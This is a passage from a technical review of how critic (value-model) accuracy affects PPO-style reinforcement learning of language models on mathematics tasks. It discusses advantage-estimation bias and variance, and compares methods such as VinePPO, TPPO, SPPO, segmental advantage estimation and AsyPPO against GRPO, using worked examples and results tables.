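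The third step of the example shows the cancellation in numbers. Suppose the policy makes the mistake one time in nine and otherwise writes a correct step from which it always succeeds, which gives the required value of 0.9. The true advantages are −0.8 for the mistake and +0.1 for the correct step. With the flat critic, the average λ = 1 advantages are −0.4 and +0.5, so both are too high by 0.4. If the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of the correct step, the derivatives of the two log-probabilities are −8/9 and 1/9. The expected gradients are then

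$$\text{perfect: } \tfrac{8}{81}(0.1+0.8) = 0.089, \qquad \text{flat: } \tfrac{8}{81}(0.5+0.4) = 0.089$$

Value errors can still change the noise in the advantages. At a prefix with true value $p$ and prediction $v$, the average squared advantage at λ = 1 is $p(1-p) + (v-p)^2$. An error of 0.2 raises this from 0.25 to 0.29 when $p$ is 0.5, and nearly doubles it, from about 0.05 to 0.09, when $p$ is 0.95. A perfect critic removes only the second term, so at prefixes with uncertain outcomes a better critic can remove only a small part of the noise.

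A more accurate baseline does not always reduce the gradient's variance. Schulman and colleagues say only that the true advantage gives almost the lowest possible variance. In the third-step example, the variance of the gradient from one response is 0.056 with the perfect critic and 0.017 with the flat one. The rare mistake has a much larger derivative than the correct step and usually ends in failure, so the flat critic's lower baseline shrinks the largest updates.

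### How errors bias the gradient at lower λ

Let $e_t = V_\phi(s_t) - V(s_t)$ be the critic's error. Substituting this into the GAE formula, with γ = 1, gives the error in the advantage:

$$-e_t + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{l-1} e_{t+l}$$

The first term is a baseline error, which cancels on average. The sum contains errors at later prefixes. Those prefixes all include token $t$, so their errors can depend on which token was chosen and need not cancel. At λ = 1 the sum is zero, and at λ = 0 it is just the error at the next prefix.

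With the flat critic at λ = 0, both versions of the third step get an advantage of zero. The expected gradient is 0 instead of 0.089, so the policy learns nothing from this mistake, no matter how many responses it generates. If a critic scored the mistake above the correct step, training would make the mistake more common. Schulman and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than variance because, even with unlimited samples, bias may keep training from converging or make it converge to a solution that is not even a local optimum.

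GAE is equivalent to rewarding the policy for each rise in predicted value, penalizing it for each fall, and discounting later changes by a factor of λ per token. For example, a critic might overrate a confident tone, so that its prediction rises by 0.3 when a confident passage begins and falls by 0.3 a hundred tokens later. The two changes cancel at λ = 1, but at λ = 0.95 the fall has a weight of only 0.6%, so the token that started the passage keeps nearly all of its undeserved credit.

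A λ of 0.95 is common in simulated robotics and Atari games, Yuan and colleagues note, where accumulated rewards are very noisy. For a language model with a single reward at the end, the weight of that reward at a token 1,000 positions earlier is

$$0.95^{1000} \approx 5\times10^{-23}$$

About 95% of the weight in the sum above falls on the next 58 tokens, so an early token gets credit only for effects that show up in the critic's values within roughly 60 tokens. If the critic outputs 0.5 at every token, credit within a failed response depends only on position. The last token gets −0.5, and the tokens ten and a hundred positions before it get −0.30 and −0.003.

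### Errors that remain in a finite batch

The cancellation at λ = 1 holds for an average over all the responses the policy could write, but an update uses only a few hundred. Li and colleagues split the remaining error into two parts. Let $z_{i,t}$ be the gradient of the log-probability of token $t$ in response $i$, and $e_{i,t}$ the critic's error there. Their averages over the response are $\bar z_i$ and $\bar e_i$, and $\operatorname{Cov}_t$ is their covariance across its positions. For $N$ responses, the gradient with the critic minus the gradient with true values is

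$$\Delta g = \underbrace{-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \bar e_i\,\bar z_i}_{\text{response-mean part}}\;\underbrace{-\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \operatorname{Cov}_t(e_{i,t},\,z_{i,t})}_{\text{within-response part}}$$

The first part gives whole responses too much or too little weight, and the second gives steps the wrong weight relative to other steps in the same response. In the four-step example, the flat critic's errors are 0, −0.1, −0.4 and +0.4. They average only −0.025, so more than 99% of the squared error is within the response. A test that compared only average predictions would miss almost all of it.

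Li and colleagues also show that each part is at most the typical size of the corresponding critic error times the typical size of the corresponding gradient. The actual error can be much smaller than these limits if positive and negative terms cancel. Quadrupling the number of responses roughly halves the random part of the error.

PPO's repeated updates and clipping weaken the invariance result. Kazemnejad and colleagues made two passes over each batch of 512 responses in groups of 64, or 16 updates per batch. Nothing is clipped at the first update, because no probability has changed yet. Later, clipping removes a token's gradient if its probability has already moved past the limit in the direction its advantage favours. For example, if a token's probability has risen by 30% and the limit is 20%, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still pushes the probability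 down at full strength. The proof relies on a sum over every token the policy could have chosen, and clipping drops some of the terms. Li and colleagues point out that critic errors can change which terms it drops.

Normalization can also turn an error in an advantage's size into an error in its sign. Kazemnejad and colleagues shift and rescale the advantages in each batch to mean zero and variance one. If the batch average is −0.1, a failed response with a predicted value of 0.3 has an advantage of −0.3, which stays negative after the shift. If the critic wrongly predicts 0.05 instead, the advantage is −0.05 and becomes positive, so training reinforces tokens from a failed response.

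The averages in the formula above divide each response's gradient by its own length, which is another small departure from the proof. The choice of token can affect the response's length, so the weight on the baseline is no longer independent of that choice.

### Most true advantages are smaller than the errors

In Kazemnejad and colleagues' MATH sample, most reasoning steps had an advantage at or near zero. In their examples about a parabola, $g(4)$ and fractions, 13 of the 18 steps had an advantage of exactly zero.

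There is also a mathematical limit on how large advantages can be. With right-or-wrong rewards, the changes in true value along a response are uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the variance of the outcome:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A_t^2\Big] = V(s_1)\big(1-V(s_1)\big) \le 0.25$$

For responses of $T$ steps, the typical (root-mean-square) advantage is therefore at most $0.5/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.16 for ten reasoning steps and 0.008 for 4,000 tokens. The critics that Chen and colleagues tested were off by 0.14 to 0.20 on average, even on familiar data.

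The problem is smaller at λ = 0 than these numbers indicate, because the advantage is a difference between two predictions and any error they share cancels. A critic that is 0.2 too high at both prefixes still gets the change right. If errors at neighbouring prefixes have a typical size of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.99, the difference has a typical error of 0.028, which is still more than three times the limit for a token in a 4,000-token response. With a flat critic, the error in each one-step advantage is as large as the true advantage, so it is tiny at most steps and large at the decisive ones.

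Correctly estimating that a step has zero advantage is also useful. VinePPO leaves such steps out of the policy's loss, and Kazemnejad and colleagues say this reduces unnecessary changes to the policy. PPO at λ = 1 cannot do the same, because the outcome gives nearly every token a nonzero advantage.

### Testing advantages against Monte Carlo values

*TPPO* compared the λ = 1 advantages from two separately trained critics with reference advantages based on Monte Carlo values, using 4,608 prefixes per critic at each stage. Over the last four stages, the running-total critic's advantages had the correct sign 15.3 to 19.9 percentage points more often than the PPO critic's. Its lead was much smaller for the sign of value changes, at 3.9 to 6.8 points with the lower noise threshold.

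The large gain is probably weak evidence about the critics. The final reward usually determines the sign of both the critic's advantage and the reference advantage, so the signs can differ only when a prediction falls outside the range from 0 to 1 or when one advantage is exactly zero. The reference advantage is zero if all 128 continuations end the same way as the original response. The scoring rule counts zero as a separate sign, so a critic that predicts 0.999 where the reference value is 1 is marked wrong.

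A sigmoid keeps the running-total critic's predictions between 0 and 1, so the critic's score is almost exactly the share of prefixes whose Monte Carlo value differs from the final reward. *TPPO* does not report that share, but the number of intervals in which the Monte Carlo value changed is a good proxy, since settled prefixes produce few changes. The third column below shows the share of intervals with a change in the TPPO run minus the share in the PPO run.

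| Training step | Gain in sign accuracy of advantages | Difference in share of intervals with a measured change | Gain in sign accuracy of value changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.8 | +1.9 | −0.1 |
| 200 | +15.3 | +13.8 | +3.9 |
| 300 | +16.6 | +14.8 | +6.4 |
| 400 | +19.9 | +19.8 | +4.6 |
| 500 | +19.4 | +18.9 | +6.8 |

All figures are in percentage points. The second and third columns nearly match at every stage, so most of the gain in advantage signs could come from the TPPO policy leaving more outcomes undecided. Predictions outside the range could explain the small remainder. *TPPO* checked the value-change result by scoring both critics on the same responses, but does not report the same check for advantages.

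Cosine similarity with the reference advantages also rose, by 0.05 to 0.12 over the last four stages, but a similar effect could explain the rise. If the share of undecided prefixes grows from 49% to 68%, as the interval counts at step 500 suggest, and their true values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, a critic that always predicts 0.5 would gain about 0.10 in cosine similarity without learning anything. The value-change test is better evidence that the running-total critic improves credit within a response.

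### One advantage per segment

One response to unreliable token-level predictions is to use fewer of them, by giving all tokens in a segment the same advantage. If the values are accurate, this does not bias the gradient, because the value at the end of a segment is an unbiased estimate of the value after any token in it, and the value at the start is a valid baseline. It does add noise, because each token also gets credit for the effects of neighbouring tokens. To save computation, VinePPO uses this approach with reasoning steps as the segments. For MATH, it splits solutions into steps at line breaks and punctuation, then splits steps longer than 100 characters at places such as equals signs.

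Gong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Segmental Advantage Estimation*, keep the learned critic but rely on its later predictions only at segment boundaries. A boundary is any token to which the policy gave a probability below 0.2. The advantage follows the usual recursion with a variable decay:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \lambda_t\,\hat A_{t+1}$$

Here $\lambda_t$ equals λ if the next token is a boundary and 1 otherwise. With λ = 0.95 and a boundary every 20 tokens, a reward 1,000 tokens away has a weight of about 0.08, compared with $5\times10^{-23}$ if λ applied at every token.

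Low-probability tokens are sensible places for boundaries. If the policy chooses a token with probability $\pi$, the magnitude of that token's advantage is at most $1-\pi$, because the value before the token is an average over possible next tokens in which the chosen token has weight $\pi$. A token with a probability of 0.99 can therefore change the value by at most 0.01. An unlikely token doesn't necessarily change the value much, since it may only be an unusual wording.

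On Qwen3-8B-Base, the method averaged 40.98% on four mathematics test sets, compared with 38.76% for PPO at λ = 1 and 38.89% for PPO with a λ that increases with response length. It scored highest on three of the four sets. Gong and colleagues also found gains with 4- and 14-billion-parameter models, and with boundary thresholds from 0.05 to 0.9.

Their theoretical argument is weaker than these results. They assume that segments have equal length and that the critic's error may grow exponentially with distance from the end of the response, and they derive an upper limit on bias that falls as segments get longer. Kazemnejad and colleagues instead measured larger errors later in the response. If the error were equally large everywhere, dividing a 1,000-token response into 50 segments would lower the limit on the harmful part of the bias by only 8%. Equal-length segments also failed to improve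 sample efficiency in Gong and colleagues' preliminary experiments, so where the boundaries fall seems to matter more than how many there are.

They also compared advantage estimates with Monte Carlo references, which they computed by sampling 32 continuations from each end of randomly chosen stretches of text. Their method had the highest correlation, above ordinary GAE at every λ they tried. But the reference assigns every token in a stretch the total change in estimated value across that stretch. A perfect estimate of single-token advantages would be near zero at most of those tokens and would correlate poorly with the reference, so the test favours coarse estimates.

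### One advantage per response

*SPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the critic only to estimate the value of the prompt, and gives every token in the response the same advantage, $R - V_\phi(s_1)$. This resembles the group-average baseline but needs only one response per prompt. Wang and colleagues argue that GRPO works because it treats the whole response as one action, which avoids the noise of token-level predictions.

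Wang and colleagues plotted an ordinary critic's predictions for ten randomly chosen problems. The predictions for correct and incorrect responses overlapped until near the end. A critic that predicts only the prompt's difficulty has an easier task, and one with 1.5 billion parameters was enough to train a 7-billion-parameter policy. That policy averaged 58.56% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.11% with a full-size critic, 57.44% for GRPO and 56.44% for PPO. The researchers report that the method reached GRPO's peak performance 5.9 times faster. It also solved two simulated control tasks with a single final reward, on which ordinary PPO made little or no progress.

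The prompt predictions were still rough. On 200 held-out prompts, their correlation with success rates measured from 64 responses was 0.64. For prompts the policy almost never solved, the critic predicted about 0.5. Nearly every token in responses to these prompts then gets an advantage of about −0.5, which adds noise but almost no information. If a group average were the baseline instead, it would be close to zero for these prompts, and so would nearly all the advantages.

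Response-level credit also discards any information a better critic could provide about individual steps. In the four-step example, it penalizes the two good steps as much as the mistake. Averaging over other responses corrects this, but the policy needs more responses to learn which step was at fault.

The example suggests that SPPO and ordinary PPO at λ = 1 should perform similarly if PPO's critic is nearly flat, because both then give almost the same credit to every token. *TPPO* compared them in four settings, and the averages on seven mathematics benchmarks mostly fit this expectation.

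| Starting model | Responses per prompt | PPO | SPPO | TPPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 8 | 34.6% | 35.6% | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 8 | 37.5% | 38.0% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 1 | 37.4% | 37.3% | 44.9% |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 54.0% | 55.4% | 64.1% |

Wang and colleagues found a larger gap on their 1.5-billion-parameter model, where SPPO scored 48.06% and PPO 44.06%. But the model had scored 44.96% before training, higher than PPO's final score, so the PPO run probably had problems beyond coarse credit. TPPO's lead of 6 to 9 points over SPPO is evidence against abandoning token-level values, although the result comes from the team that designed TPPO.

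## Whether more accurate values produce better policies

TPPO beat ordinary PPO by 7.0 points with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by 8.4 points with an 8-billion-parameter policy, but it changed the critic's loss and output as well as its accuracy. A cleaner test would keep the training method the same and change only the source of the values, and VinePPO comes closest to this.

### Replacing the critic with sampled values

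Kazemnejad and colleagues trained with VinePPO using the settings they had tuned for PPO and the same number of training responses. For both models and both datasets, VinePPO had the highest test accuracy of all the methods they compared, including GRPO and RLOO. Its lead was larger on MATH than on the easier GSM8K problems. It also had higher test accuracy at the same training accuracy.

Sampling continuations made each step slower, but VinePPO needed far fewer steps to match PPO's best accuracy on MATH.

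| | RhoMath 1.1B | DeepSeekMath 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds per step, PPO | 80 | 312 |
| Seconds per step, VinePPO | 380 | 583 |
| Reduction in steps to match PPO's best accuracy | 9 times | 2.8 times |
| Reduction in total time | 3.0 times | 1.51 times |

The 7B figures are consistent with each other. For the 1.1B model, though, taking one-ninth as many steps, each 4.75 times as long, would cut the total time by a factor of only 1.9. VinePPO's early steps may have been faster than its average step.

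The two methods also use values differently. PPO ran at λ = 1, so it subtracted the critic's prediction from the final reward, while VinePPO used the change in value across each step. Both give the same gradient on average, apart from clipping and normalization, so VinePPO's lead probably comes mainly from lower noise. Even with a perfect critic, PPO's mean squared advantage at a prefix with a value of 0.5 would be 0.25, whereas the difference between two nine-continuation averages has a noise variance of about 0.06. VinePPO's results therefore show the benefit of values accurate enough to compare from step to step, but not how much PPO would gain from the same values at λ = 1.

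Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained the 1.1B model with one, three and nine continuations per prefix. The model's accuracy rose with the number of continuations on both datasets. On MATH, using more continuations saved time overall, because the policy learned more from each of the slower steps. Only the noise in the values changed between these runs, while the formula stayed the same. For a prefix with a value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.50 with one continuation, 0.29 with three and 0.17 with nine. These errors are random, so they average out over many responses. A critic often misjudges similar prefixes in the same way, and this experiment provides little evidence about the benefit of removing such systematic errors.

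Using only a few continuations worked well, probably because many prefixes have settled outcomes. If every continuation from a prefix succeeds, a single one gives the exact value of 1, and all later steps get an advantage of zero. A critic that predicts 0.97 for the same prefix gives the next step a small amount of undeserved credit.

VinePPO had an advantage over the other methods because it sampled extra continuations, about 70 for a solution with eight steps, which it used only to estimate values. The timing comparison compares VinePPO only with PPO, so it does not show whether GRPO could have done as well by using the same computation on a larger batch.

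### Policy gains from improved critics

The generative critic of Shan and colleagues also led to a slightly better policy. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base for 200 steps and averaged its accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The policy scored 51.90% with the generative critic, 50.39% with a pretrained ordinary critic and 50.22% with GRPO. After two more runs of each baseline, the ordinary critic's average was 50.85% and GRPO's was 49.96%.

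The generative critic had only one run. It beat the ordinary critic's average by 1.05 points, which is about twice the standard error implied by the differences between runs, but that error is a rough estimate from only three runs. The whole lead came from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together have 70 problems. On the other four benchmarks, the ordinary critic did slightly better on average. The ordinary critic's lead over GRPO is smaller but more consistent, since its worst run beat GRPO's best.

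The table sets this result beside three other changes to the critic. The benchmarks and accuracy measures differ between rows.

| Change to the critic | Measured accuracy of its values | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before scoring (8B policy) | mean squared error 20% lower | 50.9% → 51.9% |
| Training at a few points, SP³O (4B) | typical within-response error 6 to 20% lower | 37.6% → 45.6% |
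| Adding up increments, TPPO (8B) | sign accuracy 50.7% → 52.7% | 37.5% → 45.9% |
| Seeing other attempts (4B) | explained variance 0.446 → 0.692 | 43.5% → 50.3% |

Methods with larger measured gains in value accuracy do not always produce larger policy gains. TPPO's critic improved by two points in the fixed-policy test, but its policy improved by more than eight. The generative critic reduced its error substantially, but its policy improved by about one point. The policy gain can also vary within one method. SP³O raised an 8-billion-parameter policy's accuracy from 48.50% to 50.51%, a quarter of its gain with the smaller model. Hista's estimates were more accurate than a critic's in all five SVEB domains, but training with them produced smaller and mixed gains.

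Two of these methods should, in theory, produce only small gains, because Shan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both set λ to 1, where value errors add noise but cancel on average. If $p(1-p)$ averages 0.1 over the prefixes, lowering the critic's mean squared error from 0.067 to 0.053 lowers the mean squared advantage from 0.167 to 0.153, or about 8%. This small reduction fits the generative critic's modest result, but makes SP³O's eight-point gain harder to attribute to accuracy alone.

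### Other explanations for the gains

A new critic can make training more stable without estimating the value of each step much more accurately. Li and colleagues found that under SP³O, the policy's updates changed less within each training iteration than under PPO. SP³O also gives long responses less weight in the critic's loss. TPPO's sigmoid output keeps predictions between 0 and 1, while an ordinary value head can predict impossible values, such as a 130% chance of success.

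Gains over PPO also depend on how well the PPO baseline works. In Shan and colleagues' experiments, PPO with a pretrained critic scored 0.9 points above GRPO on average. In the SPPO experiments with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ordinary PPO scored 1.0 point below GRPO. When a method beats PPO by several points, part of the gain may therefore come from a poor PPO run, and the method's lead over GRPO may be much smaller.

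A more direct test would start from Monte Carlo values and add known errors. One run could shift all the values in a response by the same amount, and another could flatten them while keeping their average correct. If both runs had the same mean squared error and the same policy loss, any difference between the trained policies would show which errors matter.

### The case for a better training recipe

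Qi and colleagues argue that critics have a poor reputation because of how researchers usually train them, not because they are inherently weak. They first ran a test on 1,460 problems that the model could already solve, where any sound method should bring the reward close to 100%. With ordinary PPO at λ = 1, the reward rose at first and then collapsed.

Qi and colleagues first replaced PPO with a variant called DPPO, without changing the critic. PPO usually limits a token's change in probability to 20% of its current value, so a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one of 0.001 can rise only to 0.0012. DPPO limits the absolute change instead. Training at λ = 1 then became stable, so the critic was not the main cause of this collapse.

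At λ = 0.99, where the critic's errors can bias the gradient, training became unstable again. The linear value head was predicting values well outside the range from 0 to 1. Qi and colleagues passed its output $z$ through a function that keeps predictions within the range of possible rewards. For rewards of 0 and 1, the function is

$$V_\phi = 0.5 + \frac{\arctan z}{\pi}$$

This let the training reward approach 100%. They also trained the critic directly on final rewards and stopped normalizing the advantages. Near the end of training, when almost every response is correct, advantages should shrink toward zero, but dividing them by their small standard deviation turns the remaining noise into large updates. Without normalization, the training reward was about the same and accuracy on AIME 2025 was higher.

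Qi and colleagues also tested the complete recipe, BPCO, on larger problem sets. They compared it with a group-average method that used 16 responses per prompt instead of one, with the same total number of responses per update. BPCO did better with a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 40,300 problems. It also did better with one of two 30-billion-parameter models and about equally well with the other. BPCO also beat a critic baseline that differed only in its unbounded predictions and normalized advantages.

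These results are good evidence that ordinary design choices can make a critic look worse than it needs to, but weaker evidence that token-level credit is valuable. BPCO used one response per prompt, so each update included 16 times as many different prompts, which may have helped on its own. The comparison also matched only the number of responses, and didn't count the time and memory needed to train the critic.

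Qi and colleagues tested more directly how critic accuracy affects the policy by giving the critic extra information while leaving the policy's input unchanged. The critic's explained variance rose in all three settings, but the effect on the policy varied between them.

| Training task | Extra information for the critic | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,460 mathematics problems | reference answer | AIME accuracy rose faster but peaked and declined earlier |
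| About 40,300 mathematics problems | reference answer | faster training and higher AIME accuracy |
| Open-ended prompts graded by rubric | grading rubric | no improvement |

Qi and colleagues attribute the early decline on the small problem set to overfitting and suggest that the rubric task may have been too simple to benefit. Alternatively, the critic may mainly have become better at judging whole prompts or responses, which also raises explained variance.

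### Critics and group averages at larger scale

Shen and colleagues tested critics with policies of up to 397 billion parameters. Their method, S3AC, pretrains the critic, updates it more often than the policy and uses its predictions to choose prompts. When each prompt had several responses, the table compares S3AC with GRPO-X, an improved version of GRPO. When each prompt had only one, the table compares S3AC with the better of two methods that use a batch average as the baseline.

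| Model | Responses per prompt | Best method without a critic | S3AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 42.7% | 43.3% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 16 | 29.5% | 31.4% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 8 | 76.4% | 80.5% |
| Intern-S2-397B | 8 | 85.1% | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1 | 40.4% | 43.0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 1 | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| Intern-S2-Preview-35B | 1 | 70.4% | 80.9% |

The largest gain, 10.5 points, came with one response per prompt. A batch average gives easy and hard prompts the same baseline, so a critic can help a great deal in this setting just by predicting difficulty. In the 35B runs, the two methods without a critic improved early and then declined, while S3AC kept most of its gains. Responses grew much longer under one of the methods without a critic and shorter under the other.

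When there are several responses per prompt, the group average already accounts for prompt difficulty, so a critic has to improve on that average to be useful. S3AC still gained 4.1 points at 35 billion parameters, but part of that gain came from choosing better prompts. When Shen and colleagues chose prompts uniformly, S3AC scored 79.0%, about 2.6 points above GRPO-X. They also chose prompts uniformly in the 397B run, so prompt selection does not explain the 2.2-point gain there. They did not systematically repeat the runs with different random seeds. S3AC also took 27 to 40% more time per step than GRPO-X.

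One experiment by Shen and colleagues links a critic's accuracy to the policy more closely. Only 5.0% of the initial policy's responses longer than 24,000 tokens were correct, so pretraining a critic on that policy's responses provides few examples of long solutions that succeed. The researchers pretrained another critic on responses from policies of different strengths. It predicted rewards better early in the run, and the policy trained with it learned faster and finished with higher accuracy, even though the first critic gradually caught up. Both runs started from the same policy and used the same training method, but the amount of pretraining data also differed. The researchers measured the critics' accuracy against final rewards, not Monte Carlo values.

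### Smaller critics

A critic may not need to be as large as the policy. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) found that a critic with 0.6 billion parameters could improve policies of up to 8 billion, though less than a full-size critic could. With a 14-billion-parameter policy, a single critic failed at 1.7 billion parameters but worked at 4 billion.

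They then averaged the predictions of two small critics. Training both on the same data helped little, because they started from the same model and made nearly identical predictions. Splitting the responses to each prompt between them made their predictions differ more and improved the policy. With this change, two 1.7-billion-parameter critics could train the 14-billion-parameter policy. Two 4-billion-parameter critics gave the best results, with average accuracy about 3 points above GRPO's. The complete method, AsyPPO, beat ordinary PPO by more than 6 points with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3 points with larger ones. It used about 20% less peak memory than PPO.

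AsyPPO also changes the policy's loss, so these gains do not come only from better values. The loss excludes the advantages at the 20% of tokens where the critics agree most. It also includes a term that encourages varied output, but that term excludes the 20% of tokens where the critics disagree most. In separate tests, the two changes improved accuracy by about 6 and 7 points, enough to account for most or all of the lead over PPO.

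Liu and colleagues also found that pairs of larger critics led to better policies, at every size from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Shan and colleagues found that the prediction error of ordinary critics barely changed over the same range. The training methods differ, but larger critics may help in ways that average error does not measure, such as by adapting faster as the policy changes.

### Batch size and the benefit of a critic

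Comparisons of PPO and GRPO conflict, perhaps partly because they use different numbers of responses per update. Wei and colleagues varied this number in more than 1,200 training runs, including 96 with language models. On mathematics problems with a 3-billion-parameter policy, the best version of PPO led GRPO by 1.9 to 2.7 points with 4 or 16 responses per update. With 1,024 or 4,096, GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO. On command-line tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with 128 or 512 responses, but the methods differed by at most 0.6 points with 2,048.

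Wei and colleagues explain this pattern by measuring how closely an update points in the direction of the true gradient. For a batch of $B$ responses, the expected cosine similarity is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Here $c$ is the similarity after averaging over unlimited responses, so bias lowers it, and $\nu$ measures the noise. Larger batches reduce the effect of noise but cannot raise the similarity above $c$.

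Suppose a critic that biases the gradient gives $c = 0.8$ and $\nu = 100$, while a group average gives $c = 0.95$ and $\nu = 400$. With 64 responses, the similarity is 0.50 for the critic and 0.35 for the group average. With 4,096 responses, it is 0.79 for the critic and 0.91 for the group average. The group average overtakes the critic at about 630 responses.

The training results broadly fit this explanation. When PPO relied heavily on its critic, with a low λ, GRPO overtook it on the mathematics problems from 1,024 responses onward. When PPO relied on its critic less, the two methods ended up about equal. In a simulated pendulum task with the lowest λ, GRPO overtook PPO at a batch size of 4 when episodes had 5 actions, but only at a batch size of 65,536 when they had 200. Longer episodes produced noisier gradients, so GRPO needed larger batches to catch up.

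A more accurate critic should help most when batches are small or λ is low. With small batches, noise limits learning, and a better baseline can reduce that noise. At a low λ, better predictions also reduce the bias, which larger batches cannot do. A better critic should help much less at λ = 1 with a large batch, which may be why the generative critic's gain was small when Shan and colleagues used λ = 1 and 1,024 responses per step.

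GRPO may catch up with ordinary critics at smaller batch sizes than these, because Wei and colleagues' critics had extra information. They had access to the reference answer and a worked solution in the mathematics runs, and to the grading tests in the command-line runs. The command-line comparison had only one training run per setting. Wei and colleagues measured $c$ and $\nu$ directly only in the simulated control tasks, where they could estimate the true gradient from about two million episodes.
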